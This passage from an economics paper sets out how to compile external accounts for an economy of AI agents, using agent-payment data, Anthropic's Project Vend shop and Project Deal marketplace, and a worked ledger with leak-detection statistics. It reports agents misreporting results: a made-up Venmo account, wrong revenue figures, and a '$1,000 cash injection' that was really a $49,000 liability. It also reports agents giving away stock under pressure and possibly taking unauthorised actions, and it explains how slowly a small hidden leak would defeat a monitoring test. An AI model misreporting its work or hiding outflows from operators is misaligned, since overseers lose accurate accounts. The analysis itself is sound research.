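Some newer systems combine the two. Stripe and Tempo's Machine Payments Protocol lets an agent pay by stablecoin or by card (Armani 2026, *Dune Digest 051*). An agent can also open a "session" with a spending limit and make many small payments without a blockchain transaction for each. Dune, a data company, includes only the protocol's on-chain payments in its table of agent payments, so the table omits card purchases and may show a thousand calls in one session as a single settlement. Dune also labels every payment in the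 table as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence, although a wallet that pays itself through x402 would receive the same label.

Agents probably spend more through subscriptions and invoices than through cards. A firm whose agents call a language model thousands of times a day usually gets a monthly bill from the model's provider. Yang estimates that spending on models, hosting, data retrieval and other software for agents could reach $80 billion to $100 billion in 2026. He starts from the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which he puts at an annual rate of nearly $80 billion, subtracts consumer subscriptions and adds other suppliers. The estimate is rough, and it overstates agents' costs because many programs that call these models are not agents. Even so, these bills total thousands of times what x402 has carried.

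The payment method can determine whether a purchase is counted. If an agent pays a cent through x402 to use a model, the census includes it. If its principal pays a cent for the same use through a monthly bill, no on-chain count does. A compiler could treat that bill as a transaction between two residents of the human economy and leave it out of the external account. The compiler could also treat it as a gift from the principal to the agent, which then imports the service, much as compilers record humanitarian aid. The balance would be zero either way, but only the second treatment would add the bill to the agent economy's imports.

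Forsy's $36 billion is a measure of output, not of spending. Forsy defines agent GDP as the net economic value that deployed agents add, after adjusting for overlap with human work, software and the agents' own running costs. It has four components:

- the extra speed or quality an agent gives to a person's work;
- revenue where an agent completes the commercially decisive step;
- income from services that agents deliver, such as research reports;
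- reusable assets that agents produce, such as code.

Forsy multiplies a country's economic output by the share of work that is digital, the share of that work agents could do, the share they already do, and the share of the credit they deserve, rather than adding up transactions. If each of the four shares is a quarter too high, the result is 2.4 times what it should be. Forsy also claims that agents generate between $2.80 and $4.30 of value for each dollar of running costs in its ten largest countries. If that value is the same as agent GDP, running costs are about $8 billion to $13 billion a year, roughly a tenth of Yang's estimate in the same report.

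"Agent GDP" has no agreed meaning. BlockEden (2026), a blockchain services company, reports that Virtuals' own measure of it had reached $479 million by March 2026, while the agents had earned about $1.16 million. Per completed job, that is $271 of "GDP" and 66 cents of revenue. Such a gap would arise if Virtuals counted money that agents only handled for clients, just as Second Life's "GDP" may have counted the same money each time someone spent it.

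Recording error seems small compared with the effect of choosing what to count as agent spending. Bitquery's repeated queries differed by about 0.01 per cent, and totals from independent teams that counted the same kind of payment differed by 1 per cent, or 40 per cent if Keyrock is included. TRM's permissive total is more than 12 times its strict one. If every payer left after the screens is an agent, the total is 167 times the strict total, and if firms' bills for their agents also count, it is hundreds of thousands of times the strict total. Better blockchain data would narrow this range very little, but wallet providers and principals could narrow it much more because they know which wallets an AI agent controls and which bills it ran up.

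## Anthropic's shop and marketplace trials, set out as external accounts

The sponsor of a small trial knows which purchases an agent made and who paid to run its model, information nobody can get from a blockchain. Two trials by Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, are therefore good test cases for an external account. In Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices. In Project Deal, copies of Claude bought and sold employees' belongings on their behalf. Anthropic and its partner could probably compile nearly complete accounts of both, but Anthropic has published few of the totals an outside compiler would need.

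### The shop

Anthropic ran the first phase of Project Vend with the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026). The shop in the San Francisco office consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shopkeeper was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff called Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

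Customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, picked up their own goods and paid through the app Venmo. Claudius ordered stock by emailing Andon Labs, which posed as wholesalers and also restocked the shop for an hourly fee. Claudius lost money, mainly because it sold tungsten cubes below cost, handed out discount codes and gave some goods away.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and let Claudius see what each item had cost. Another agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and a third designed T-shirts and other merchandise. By December 2025 the business had two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). Claudius still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to check each purchase. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon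 Labs, later said he didn't think humans could do much better than the office machine (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*), but he gave no figures.

Late in 2025 Anthropic also lent the system to the Wall Street Journal for three weeks. Joanna Stern, the reporter who looked after the machine, described the result in an article that To Vima republished. Her colleagues persuaded Claudius to stop charging, and it gave away nearly all its stock.

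### Which lines can be filled in

A compiler can draw up an account by treating the shop and the agents that run it as residents of the agent economy and everyone else, including Anthropic and Andon Labs, as nonresidents. Sales to employees are then exports, goods from Andon are imports, and Seymour Cash's orders to Claudius are domestic. The table shows the entries an outsider could fill in for each trial.

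| Line | Phase one | Phase two | Wall Street Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to people | Missing | Published in part: $2,649.20 during one quarter | Missing |
| Purchases from suppliers | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Fees for restocking | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Goods given away | Missing, apart from examples | Missing, though the number halved | Missing, but "nearly all" the stock |
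| Sponsor's starting cash | Published by the press: $1,000 | Missing | Published by the press: $1,000 |
| Change in cash | Derivable from press figures: a fall of over $200 | Missing, though a chart shows profits | Derivable: a fall of over $1,000 |
| Running the model | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Unpaid human work | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Anthropic's published version of Claudius's phase-one instructions leaves the starting balance blank. The figures in the table come from Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*, which reports that the shop began with $1,000 and ended with less than $800. We can't work out the volume of trade from a loss of roughly $200, which could result from sales of $500 and costs of $700 or from sales of $2,000 and costs of $2,200.

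The loss may not be a change in cash. Anthropic's chart shows the shop's "net value", which fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes. If the chart had valued stock at cost, the line would have stayed flat, because the shop would have swapped cash for goods of equal value. The chart must therefore omit stock or value it at what customers would pay. An external account records the purchase as an import when it happens, whether or not the shop sells the cubes, so a profitable shop can run a large deficit in a month of heavy buying.

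The best sales figure for phase two comes from a message from Seymour Cash to Claudius. It gives revenue of $408.75 for one day and $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, with $12,287.25 still to go. But 15,000 − 2,649.20 is 12,350.80, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The discrepancy is only $63.55, but it shows the risk of using an agent's own reports as a source. According to Lichtenberg, another of Andon's agents noted in a later demonstration at Fortune magazine that it had obtained items it had never ordered.

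Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than $14,000 in total sales from seven machines at several companies, or about $2,000 per machine. The machines probably include Anthropic's, since one of the agents in the report trades under the same name, "Vendings and Stuff". Andon says none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff intervened regularly.

The Wall Street Journal's figures can be read in two ways. The shop started with $1,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, and Stern wrote that it was later more than $1,000 "in the red". If she meant that it had lost slightly more than its starting money, its balance was just below zero. If she meant that its balance was below minus $1,000, somebody must have lent or given it another $1,000, which would need its own line in the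 accounts. One of its purchases, a PlayStation 5, went back to the seller, and a refund would cancel that import.

Even the starting money could be recorded in two ways. If the sponsor keeps whatever is left at the end, it has invested in the shop, and the shop's cash and liabilities both rise by $1,000. If the sponsor gave the money away, the compiler records a $1,000 transfer instead of a liability.

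### Free compute

The published part of Claudius's instructions sets a fee for physical work but includes no charge for the computing time needed to run the model, so the shop apparently got that time free. A balance-of-payments compiler would record it like humanitarian aid, as an import of the service and an equal transfer received.

The next table shows the effect with invented figures, though the fall in cash from $1,000 to $800 roughly matches what Gadget Review reported. The shop sells goods for $600, buys $700 of stock and pays $100 for restocking. It also receives compute worth $300 and unpaid work worth $150, and gives away goods worth $50.

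| | Cash record only | Compute entered once | Compute entered twice | Free work and giveaways added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to people | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Goods given away | – | – | – | 50 |
| Stock bought | −700 | −700 | −700 | −700 |
| Paid restocking | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Compute | – | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| Unpaid work | – | – | – | −150 |
| Balance of goods and services | −200 | −500 | −500 | −600 |
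| Transfers received | – | – | 300 | 450 |
| Transfers paid | – | – | – | −50 |
| Current balance | −200 | −500 | −200 | −200 |
| Change in cash | −200 | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Errors and omissions | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

In the cash record, the shop looks close to supporting itself, since it would break even if it took in a third more for the same goods. Once the compiler enters the compute as an import, the deficit in goods and services is $500, and sales would have to rise by 83 per cent to cover it. The current balance is still −$200 because the gift offsets the import. Errors and omissions are zero in both versions because the cash record leaves out both the import and the gift.

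In the second column, the compiler takes imports from Anthropic's usage logs and everything else from the shop's bank statement. This records the compute but not the gift that covered its cost, so errors and omissions become +300. That looks like an unrecorded inflow of money, and in a sense it is one, since the sponsor paid $300 that the shop would otherwise have owed.

A shop's cash balance can't show how much the shop depends on a sponsor. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine, ranks models by the money in their account at the end. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads, with an average of $15,514.70. In a real shop, free inputs would raise the final balance without being recorded in it.

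The compiler also needs a price for the compute. Anthropic sells access to Claude, so the natural choice is the list price, which an ordinary customer would pay for the same usage, but Anthropic has not published the shop's usage. The list price could also overstate what the compute was worth to the shop. Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", and once counted 12 hours and 47 minutes of it. A shop paying its own bill would presumably have stopped them. But a factory that leaves its lights on all night still buys the electricity, and statisticians count it. The list price therefore seems the better choice, although it makes the sponsor look more generous when the agents waste more.

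One outsider may supply the shop's compute while another pays for it. Andon Labs also used models from other companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5, and presumably paid for them. The shop would then import compute from OpenAI and receive the transfer from Andon Labs.

### Unpaid work

Andon's hourly fee for restocking is an ordinary import, but the shop also received work it didn't pay for. Andon answered its questions for free. Anthropic's staff in New York and London stocked the machines there. At the Wall Street Journal, Stern received the deliveries, loaded the machine and, because it had no sensors, logged its contents.

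National statisticians generally don't put a value on volunteers' time. But Stern's newspaper was paying her while she worked, so her work is closer to a service that the newspaper donated. The compiler could enter it as an import and a transfer received, valued at Andon's hourly rate if Andon disclosed it. The rates the agent itself offers are a worse guide. For example, when an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

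The sponsor's share can be much bigger for larger businesses. Andon Labs opened a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in 2026 and put a Claude-based agent, Luna, in charge. It gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). If Luna had to pay the rent, it would use up $90,000 of the $100,000 in the first year. If Andon pays the rent separately, a cash record of Luna's spending omits one of the shop's largest costs. The same applies to the wages of the shop's two human workers, whom Luna selected but Andon formally employs.

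### Goods and credit given away

When Claudius gave someone a tungsten cube, the shop exported a cube and made a transfer of the same value. If someone took a cube without paying, that was theft, which the balance of payments leaves out. The shop had no locks, and Claudius could not tell who had taken what. A stocktake could show that goods were missing, but only the Slack messages could show which ones Claudius had agreed to give away. At the Wall Street Journal, the distinction between gifts and theft hardly mattered after Claudius set every price to zero.

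A discounted sale is recorded at the price paid, so if an employee pays $2.25 for a $3 drink, the export is $2.25. It seems reasonable to split a sale into a purchase and a gift only when the price is nominal, as in the "happy hour" at one of Andon's machines, when an agent offered even special orders for $1.

Another of Claudius's mistakes could have affected errors and omissions. For a time, it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. Anthropic does not say whether anyone did. If a customer had sent $3 to a stranger's account and taken a drink, the checkout would have recorded an export of $3, but the shop's account would have shown no receipt. Errors and omissions would have been −$3, the same sign as for an Italian exporter whose money went to Zurich, although in this case nobody would have been hiding money.

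After Seymour Cash arrived, giveaways fell by half and discounts by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund reverses an earlier sale. Store credit is a liability, because the shop owes the customer goods, and it does not appear in a cash record.

An extreme case from Andon Labs shows how large the omission can be. During the happy hour, a customer talked the agent into selling him $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and then into letting him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent reported a $1,000 "major cash injection" to Andon, but the shop had received no cash and owed $49,000 more than before. At face value, the account would show a $49,000 transfer paid and $49,000 in new liabilities. Face value is surely too high, though, since a shop with about $1,000 could never have honoured the debt.

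### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for second-hand goods that the company ran among its San Francisco staff for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. A Claude agent for each employee then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Afterwards the employees met and handed over the goods.

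The $4,000 in sales does not count as trade of an agent economy, because the agents never owned anything. One of them sold a folding bicycle for $65 on behalf of a colleague called Celine, and the buyer's agent accepted for a colleague called Rowan. Ownership passed from Celine to Rowan, who owed her the $65, just as an estate agent who sells a house does not become its owner. Both parties to each sale are people in the human economy, so none of the sales crosses the boundary between the two economies.

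The payments would not have revealed the trade either. Anthropic gave each participant a $100 budget and paid it out at the end as a gift card, plus the value of what they had sold and minus the value of what they had bought. If Rowan and Celine made no other trades, he would have received $35 and she $165, the same $200 in total as if they had never traded. The cards for all 69 people should total $6,900 whatever the agents agreed, as long as nobody ended up owing money. A compiler who saw only the cards would find payments from an employer to its staff.

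The agents' messages are also an unreliable record of trade. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and the agents made 782 deals across them. Only the 186 deals in one version led to an exchange of goods, and participants didn't know which version was real until the end. Counting every agreement as a trade would have given more than four times the actual number.

The other versions also let Anthropic compare models. In one comparison, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold the bicycle for $65, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 sold it to the same buyer for $38. The $27 difference would pass from one employee to another, so it wouldn't appear in an external account even though the choice of agent caused it.

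The result changes if agents hold value themselves. The table compares the actual arrangement with one in which agents buy the goods from their owners and resell them at the same price. The last row covers the only purchase in the trial that an agent made for itself. An employee, Mikaela, told her agent it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3.

| Treatment | Exports | Imports | Transfers received | Current balance |
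|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents represent people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents buy and resell all the goods | about $4,000 | about $4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude owns the ping-pong balls | 0 | $3 | $3 | 0 |

All three current balances are zero, but the volume of trade ranges from nothing to about $8,000, counting both directions.

If the compiler counted the agents as residents of an agent economy, their work for their principals would need entries too. The agents received free compute and provided a free service, finding buyers and negotiating. If the compiler valued the service at the cost of the compute, say $200, the account would show the compute as an import of $200 with a matching transfer received, and the service as an export of $200 with a matching transfer paid. In the survey after the trial, 46 per cent said they would pay for such an agent. If the agent kept the fee, the service would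 be an ordinary export. If Anthropic collected it, a simpler account would treat the whole service as a sale by Anthropic to people, with nothing crossing the boundary between the two economies.

The ping-pong balls are a doubtful example of an agent holding value, because Anthropic keeps them in its office on Claude's behalf and could presumably throw them away. If Mikaela had instead put the $3 into a wallet that only her agent could spend from, the transfer would have been matched in the financial account by a $3 increase in the agent economy's assets.

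## A worked balance of payments for a bounded agent economy

The quarterly ledger worked through below is a construction, with invented figures, because nobody appears to have published a real one.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, come closest to a published equivalent. They imagine all of America's data centres and AI laboratories on one island, which imports labour and electricity from the human economy and sells it AI services. They estimate the island's output, which they call AI GDP, at $251 billion for 2025. Their calculation also supplies two lines of a current account, $164 billion in sales of services and $23 billion in payments for electricity and labour.

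The island also imports its chips and data centres, so its trade surplus is smaller than the $141 billion difference. Korinek and McKelvey can leave this equipment out because, in GDP, the investment cancels the import. A current account has no such offset, so if the equipment cost more than $141 billion, the island ran a trade deficit. The sales figure is also largely an assumption. Korinek and McKelvey had little data on how companies divide computing between training models and serving customers, so they assumed an even split and set sales at 1.5 times the cost of the computing that served customers. Their method counts free chatbot use, which a compiler would have to match with a transfer. They don't estimate the profits that the island's owners take, and they include no financial account, so there are no errors and omissions to study.

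Other papers place AI beyond a national border. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) models a country whose local service firms, such as accountants, delegate work to foreign AI agents, and whose exporters help earn the money to pay for them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) has fuller accounts, with balance sheets for households, firms, the government and the rest of the world, and a licence fee that goes abroad to the owners of the AI models. But its simulation generates both entries for every transaction, so neither can go missing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds a "resource leak" to a model of economic growth. Agents use up resources that people could have consumed or invested, while their huge number of transactions raises measured GDP. The leak is a variable in the model, but it represents a loss to people that someone might want to measure.

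### Where to draw the boundary

A compiler must first decide who resides in the agent economy, and under national accounting rules nobody does. A draft chapter of the UN's 2025 standard for national accounts assigns residence to "institutional units", which must be able to own assets, take on debts and be legally responsible for their decisions. A full set of accounts for each unit must also exist or at least make sense to compile. Only households and legal or social entities, such as companies and governments, qualify. AI agents do not, because they cannot own assets or be held legally responsible. Xu (2026) likewise notes in *The Agent Economy* that agents have no legal identity of their own and cannot hold assets or receive payments directly. A program may control the key to an x402 wallet, but the money in it belongs to a person or a firm. The IMF's *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of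 BPM7, classes AI systems as a special type of software. Strictly speaking, an agent is therefore part of its principal's equipment, and whatever it earns is the principal's income.

Statisticians invent units when they need them. If a foreigner owns land in a country, compilers create an artificial resident to own it. If an unincorporated business behaves like a company and keeps complete accounts, compilers treat it as separate from its owner. Claudius's shop might qualify as such a business, but an assistant that spends its user's money on flights would not. Under the UN chapter, an economic territory can also be any area or jurisdiction for which someone needs statistics. But a unit normally has to stay in a territory for a year, or intend to, for its centre of economic interest to be there. Many agents exist for only a few minutes, so the compiler needs something more durable to mark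 the boundary.

One option is to count a wallet as resident if its provider has registered it as controlled by an agent. Compilers already use a similar rule for companies with no office or staff, which they assign to the country of incorporation. A register is easy to apply, and each wallet has a balance to track. But it omits any agent whose principal doesn't register it, and it includes people who spend from an agent's wallet themselves. For a shared wallet, the compiler might borrow the rule for airlines that run a single operation across several countries, which is to divide the operation between those countries.

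If agents had their own currency, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, the compiler could instead draw the border where that currency is exchanged for ordinary money. Conversions are easy to count, but the currency someone holds is a poor guide to residence. A Turkish saver who keeps dollars at home does not live in the United States. Under this rule, a speculator who bought agent currency would count as a resident of the agent economy, while an agent that earned dollars would not. The exchange would also record only money. If a person converts $100 and spends it on an agent's research, and the agent's owner converts it back, the records would show $100 in and $100 out but not the research.

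A platform is a more promising boundary because its operator records both the order and the payment. The compiler would still have to correct for how platforms handle money. Suppose a person pays $100 for a translation, and the platform keeps $10 and passes $90 to the agent that did the work. The IMF asks compilers to "reroute" such payments, as if the buyer had paid the seller in full and the seller had then paid the platform's fee. If the platform's operator is outside the agent economy, that economy exports $100 of translation and imports $10 of intermediation. Recording only the $90 would give the right balance but understate trade in both directions. A platform's membership is a less reliable guide to who belongs to the agent economy, since human translators may sell on the same site and agents may sell elsewhere. In Project Deal, agents did all the bargaining in one marketplace, but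 every sale was between two people.

Finally, the compiler could classify each payment by who initiated it. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, describe a shift from "click-to-pay", where a person starts each payment, to "decide-to-pay", where software decides within limits a person has set. They note that people still typically review and complete purchases. If an agent finds a book, compares prices and recommends a seller, but the buyer clicks the button, the purchase falls outside the agent economy even though the agent did nearly all the work. A more serious problem is that this rule classifies payments rather than owners. The same wallet could move in and out of the agent economy within a day, so the compiler couldn't assign its remaining balance to either economy at the end of the quarter.

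| Boundary | Wrongly included | Wrongly left out | Can the compiler track holdings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered wallets | Registered scripts; people using an agent's wallet | Agents with unregistered wallets | Yes |
| Dedicated currency | People who hold the currency | Agents paid in ordinary money | Only in that currency |
| Platform | People who trade on it | Agents that trade elsewhere | Only balances kept on the platform |
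| Who initiated the payment | Automatic payments that involve no AI | Purchases that an agent arranged and a person approved | No |

The ledger below uses registered wallets because it must include a balance for every resident. This means leaks would most obviously occur through unregistered wallets.

### One quarter's accounts

Suppose the register lists several hundred wallets, each belonging to a small business that agents run for an outside owner. In one quarter these businesses sell research, translation and code worth 900 to people and ordinary firms. They import computing, data and other goods worth 600, including 50 of computing that a sponsor donates. They pay their owners 200 in profits. Sales between registered wallets are domestic, so the compiler leaves them out, whether or not the wallets have the same owner.

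The wallets hold USDC, a claim on an outside company, so their balances count as the agent economy's foreign assets. Gateway holdings are the total balance of all registered wallets, which the gateway operators can read at any time.

| Line | Amount | Where the compiler gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to the human economy | +900 | Agents' delivery logs |
| Purchases paid for | −550 | Suppliers' invoices |
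| Donated computing | −50 | The sponsor's usage log, at list price |
| Profits paid to owners | −200 | Owners' reports |
| Transfers received | +50 | The compiler's own entry, to match the donated computing |
| Current balance | +150 | |
| Rise in gateway holdings | +120 | Wallet balances at the start and end of the quarter |
| Errors and omissions | −30 | |

The capital balance is zero, so the calculation is:

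current balance = 900 − 600 − 200 + 50 = 150

errors and omissions = 120 − 150 = −30.

The wallets contain 30 less than the other records imply. An agent may have delivered a report that the customer never paid for, or bought something without anyone filing the invoice. An owner may also have taken out more profit than he reported. A gateway operator can search its log for payments with no invoice and the delivery logs for sales with no payment. The donated computing cannot be the cause, because the compiler added a transfer of the same value.

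The surplus of 150 belongs to the businesses' owners, since agents own nothing. When a foreign subsidiary keeps part of its profit, statisticians treat that part as if the subsidiary had paid it out and the owners had immediately reinvested it. Applying this rule to the agent economy adds 150 to income paid and 150 to liabilities to the owners. The current balance falls to zero and the financial balance to 120 − 150 = −30, so errors and omissions are still −30. Under this rule, an agent economy owned entirely by outsiders records no saving, however much money is in its wallets.

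That result follows from legal ownership, which may not match who controls the money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a future in which autonomous AI keeps part of the income from capital and AI and spends it on more computing and robots. The paper uses the same variable for this share as for income that foreigners take out of a country. According to the IMF, an asset's benefits accrue to its "economic owner". If the legal owners could no longer withdraw the 150, assigning it to them would hide the loss that people might want an external account to measure. A compiler could avoid this by publishing retained profits on a separate line, so that readers could calculate the current balance either way.

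### Five leaks

An unreported purchase is the easiest leak to detect. Suppose an agent pays 30 from a registered wallet for data and the compiler never receives the invoice. The wallet's balance falls but recorded purchases do not rise, so errors and omissions are −30. Once the compiler finds the purchase, imports rise to 630, the current balance falls to 120, and errors and omissions return to zero.

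Suppose an agent sells advice for 40, takes the payment in an unregistered wallet and spends it all on computing. Recorded exports and imports are both 40 too low, so the current balance is still correct. The financial balance is also correct because the wallet is empty. If the agent had kept the 40, both balances would have been 40 too low, as with the exporter's undeclared foreign account, and errors and omissions would still not have changed. To find the missing transactions, the compiler would have to rely on mirror statistics, here the records of the customer or the computing company.

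Computing imports can also be checked without payment data. The IMF points out that if an economy produces no cloud computing of its own, data on how much its businesses use could provide a reliable estimate of its imports. This would apply to an agent economy whose servers all belong to outsiders. If providers' meters showed that agents had used computing worth 340 in the quarter, and invoices and donations accounted for only 300, the agents must have paid for the other 40 in some other way or received it free. The check works only if providers can distinguish agents' usage from everyone else's.

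An owner can also take profits out through prices. Suppose an agent business buys computing from another of its owner's companies for 100, when an unrelated customer would have paid 75. The extra 25 is really profit. Recorded purchases are 25 too high and recorded profits 25 too low, so the current balance and errors and omissions do not change. Mirror statistics don't reveal the error because the supplier's books also show 100. According to the UN chapter, companies with the same owner may trade with each other for different reasons than unrelated companies would. A price check would reveal the overpayment because computing has public list prices. A one-off research report has none, so an owner who faced a tax or limit on profits would do better to overpay for research.

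Barter bypasses the gateway and leaves even less evidence. An agent might give a firm data worth 20 in exchange for a translation worth 20. The UN lists barter among the non-monetary transactions that accounts should cover, so exports and imports should both rise by 20. But there is no price to check, and the firm's records help only if it logs what it received.

The last case combines two errors that would each be visible alone. An agent makes a purchase of 30 for which nobody files an invoice, and a customer pays 30 for a report that is missing from the delivery logs. The missing purchase contributes −30 to errors and omissions and the missing sale contributes +30, so the total is zero, although checking individual payments would find both errors.

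| Leak | Effect on errors and omissions | Visible in the residual? | Visible in mirror records? | Visible in price checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported purchase of 30 from a registered wallet | −30 | Yes | Yes, in the supplier's | No |
| 40 earned and spent through an unregistered wallet | 0 | No | Yes, if the other party knows it dealt with an agent | No |
| Overpayment of 25 to an affiliate | 0 | No | No | Yes, if a comparable price exists |
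| Barter of 20 | 0 | No | Only if the partner logs what it receives | No |
| Missing purchase of 30 and missing sale of 30 | −30 + 30 = 0 | No | Yes | No |

If all five leaks occurred in the same quarter, errors and omissions would still be −30, exactly as in the ledger. True sales would be 900 + 40 + 20 + 30 = 990. True purchases would be 600 + 30 + 40 − 25 + 20 + 30 = 695, and owners would have received 225 in profits. The true current balance would then be

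990 − 695 − 225 + 50 = 120,

which equals the rise in gateway holdings. The compiler would have missed trade worth 210 and recorded 25 of profits as purchases. The current balance, though, would be wrong by only 30. An account with these leaks would still give a fair idea of whether the agent economy was gaining or losing money, but it would be much less reliable as a measure of how much value crossed the boundary.

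Agents can also move value without payment by taking unauthorised actions, such as copying a firm's customer records. The UN defines a transaction as an interaction by mutual agreement, so a balance of payments would leave out these losses. Adding them on a separate line would be difficult because, as *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues, there is no defensible exchange rate between an exposed customer record and a dollar.

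### How long a leak takes to show

A gateway operator could compile the accounts weekly and watch for a growing gap. Suppose that, without any leak, weekly errors and omissions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 20. Agents then begin spending 10 a week from registered wallets on unreported purchases. Ordinary errors would easily hide the leak in a single week, so the operator adds up errors and omissions over successive weeks. After n weeks the leak has contributed −10n to the total. How soon it becomes noticeable depends on how the ordinary errors accumulate.

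If each week's error is independent of the others, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. The variance is 400 for one week and 400n for n weeks, so the standard deviation of the total is 20√n. The leak reaches three standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out chance, when

10n = 3 × 20√n, so √n = 6 and n = 36.

Now suppose that every error is a delay. For example, a payment leaves a wallet this week but the invoice arrives next week, so this week's error is reversed in the next. Let uₙ be the net amount still waiting for its matching record at the end of week n. The error in week n is then uₙ − uₙ₋₁, and over n weeks the errors add up to

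(u₁ − u₀) + (u₂ − u₁) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁) = uₙ − u₀.

Everything between the first and last amounts cancels. If the amounts waiting each week are independent and equally variable, uₙ − u₀ has the same standard deviation as a single week's error, which is 20, no matter how many weeks pass. The leak reaches three standard deviations when

10n = 3 × 20, so n = 6.

If the operator had matched every record before starting, u₀ would be zero, the standard deviation would be about 14, and the leak would reach the threshold in week 5.

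By the time it reached the threshold, the leak would have cost 360 if the errors were independent and 60 if they were delays. The difference is greater for smaller leaks. A leak takes (60 ÷ weekly leak)² weeks to reach the threshold if errors are independent, and 60 ÷ weekly leak weeks if they are delays.

| Weekly leak | Weeks with independent errors | Weeks with delays |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 3 |
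| 10 | 36 | 6 |
| 5 | 144 | 12 |
| 2 | 900 | 30 |

If errors were independent, someone who knew how the operator tested for leaks could take 2 a week for more than 17 years before reaching the threshold.

Actual errors would be a mixture of delays and independent errors. If delays accounted for half of the weekly variance, a leak of 10 a week would reach the threshold in week 19. If they accounted for nine-tenths, it would reach it in week 8. The operator can estimate the mixture from the correlation between past errors in consecutive weeks, which is zero if the errors are independent and −0.5 if they are all delays, since a week with a high error then tends to precede a low one.

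This suggests that chasing unmatched payments should take priority over reducing the size of errors. Halving the size of independent errors would bring detection forward from week 36 to week 9. Chasing every unmatched payment until its invoice arrived would turn the errors into delays and bring detection forward to week 6, even if each week's first figures were no more accurate than before.

The leak's own total reaches the threshold in these weeks. Ordinary errors could push the observed total to either side, so the operator has only an even chance of finding it beyond the threshold then. For a nine-in-ten chance, assuming normally distributed errors, the operator would have to wait until week 74 with independent errors or week 9 with delays. Checking every week also makes a false alarm more likely than checking once.

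The ledger's residual of −30 is weak evidence by this standard. If weekly errors are independent, the residual over a 13-week quarter would have a standard deviation of about 72, so −30 is well within the ordinary range. If the errors are delays, the standard deviation would be 20, and −30 would still be only 1.5 standard deviations from zero. The operator could rule out a leak of 10 a week only if the errors are delays, because the leak would have pushed the residual to around −130, five standard deviations from the observed value. Waiting longer would not reveal an unregistered wallet, an overpayment to an affiliate or barter, because they add nothing to the weekly error.

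### Who would report

The records needed for such a ledger are scattered, and nobody seems to collect them in a common form. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) says that a causal study of agents' effects would need harmonised data on delegated tasks, settlement through protocols, the completeness of audit logs and how often people override the software. It uses broader indicators instead, such as investment in AI and electricity demand from data centres.

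Gateways are the natural place to start collecting data. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends a permeable sandbox in which operators define, monitor and gate every channel for inputs and outputs. Operators who did this for safety could also supply weekly totals and wallet balances with little extra work. Human checks on agents' outputs may become infeasible at high volumes, according to the paper, but compilers would have an easier task because they can use totals and examine a sample afterwards.

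Wallet providers could maintain the register and identify affiliates for price checks. Principals could report what their agents were supposed to buy and the bills they paid by card or bank transfer. Davidovic and Tourpe discuss audit trails and mandates, which set out what an agent may do on a user's behalf. A principal's software could use both to produce most of the report automatically. Davidovic and Tourpe also divide a payment into forming the intention, authorising the payment and settling it. Banks and blockchains mainly record settlement, so a compiler would need a reference number linking each settlement to its mandate.

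A compiler shouldn't rely only on reports from principals, because an owner who overpays an affiliate to move profits would also be the one reporting the price. It would be safer to get purchase data from suppliers, balances from gateways and ownership data from wallet providers. These parties have different interests, so their figures can disagree.

Reporting every payment would be too expensive. If each report cost a hundredth of a cent, it would add 10 per cent to the cost of a $0.001 purchase. Exempting small payments would be cheaper but could create the same kind of steady gap as the banks' 12,500-euro threshold in Slovakia. A random sample avoids this problem. Suppose the compiler draws 1,000 payments for purchases, with the chance of selection proportional to each payment's value, and finds that 30 have no invoice. About 3 per cent of the value of purchases is missing from the records,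 give or take 1 percentage point. For paid purchases of about 550 a quarter, that is about 17, give or take about 6.

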